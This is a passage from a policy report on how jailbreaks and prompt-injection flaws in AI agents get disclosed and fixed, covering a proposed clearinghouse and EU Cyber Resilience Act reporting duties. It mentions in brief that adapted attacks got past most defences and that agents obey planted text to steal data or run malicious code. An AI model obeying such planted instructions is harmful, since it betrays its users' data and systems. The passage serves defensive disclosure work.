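Publishing a description but not the prompts would also suit prompt injection. The clearinghouse could solve the problem of whom to notify, at least among the developers that joined it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but this is doubtful if "fix" means more than blocking one version, because Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks. The clearinghouse could therefore report a short repair time for a jailbreak that still worked after small changes. It should have someone try such changes before recording a fix.

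Part of the scheme already exists in Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected vendors and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

### What EU law now requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. The duty covers products that were already on sale, and national authorities enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*.

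The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. These reports go to a national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, not to the public.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* says this duty begins once the manufacturer is aware of the problem, but lists no deadline in hours. A manufacturer could therefore inform the authorities within a day and take longer to warn users.

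The act's criteria, as set out in Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, cover many agents, though they don't mention agents as a separate category. The law applies to software that a company supplies commercially for people to install, and to the processing on the company's own servers that the software needs to work. A commercial coding agent on a programmer's laptop would therefore normally qualify, including the part the vendor runs in the cloud. An agent that people use only through a browser would not qualify as a product by itself.

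Free open-source software is outside the act unless somebody makes money from it. An agent that is free to use can still be covered if its manufacturer uses it to sell other services. Whether Cline is covered would depend on its business arrangements, and OpenClaw's volunteers may have no duty to report. Organisations that support open-source projects will have limited reporting duties from 11 December 2027, when most of the act's other requirements also take effect.

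The reporting duty would not have applied to most of the flaws in Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, even for covered products. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the duty covers a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own computer is not enough. The law therefore does little to get privately reported flaws fixed faster before an attack. However, a compromised release channel like Cline's can count as a severe incident even if users suffer little harm.

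The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. If nobody reads the security inbox, that assessment may start late. A vendor might also argue that an agent is working as intended when it obeys planted text. Regulators could rule out this argument by stating that an attack which makes an agent steal data or run malicious code is reportable, even if the vendor considers the model's behaviour intended.
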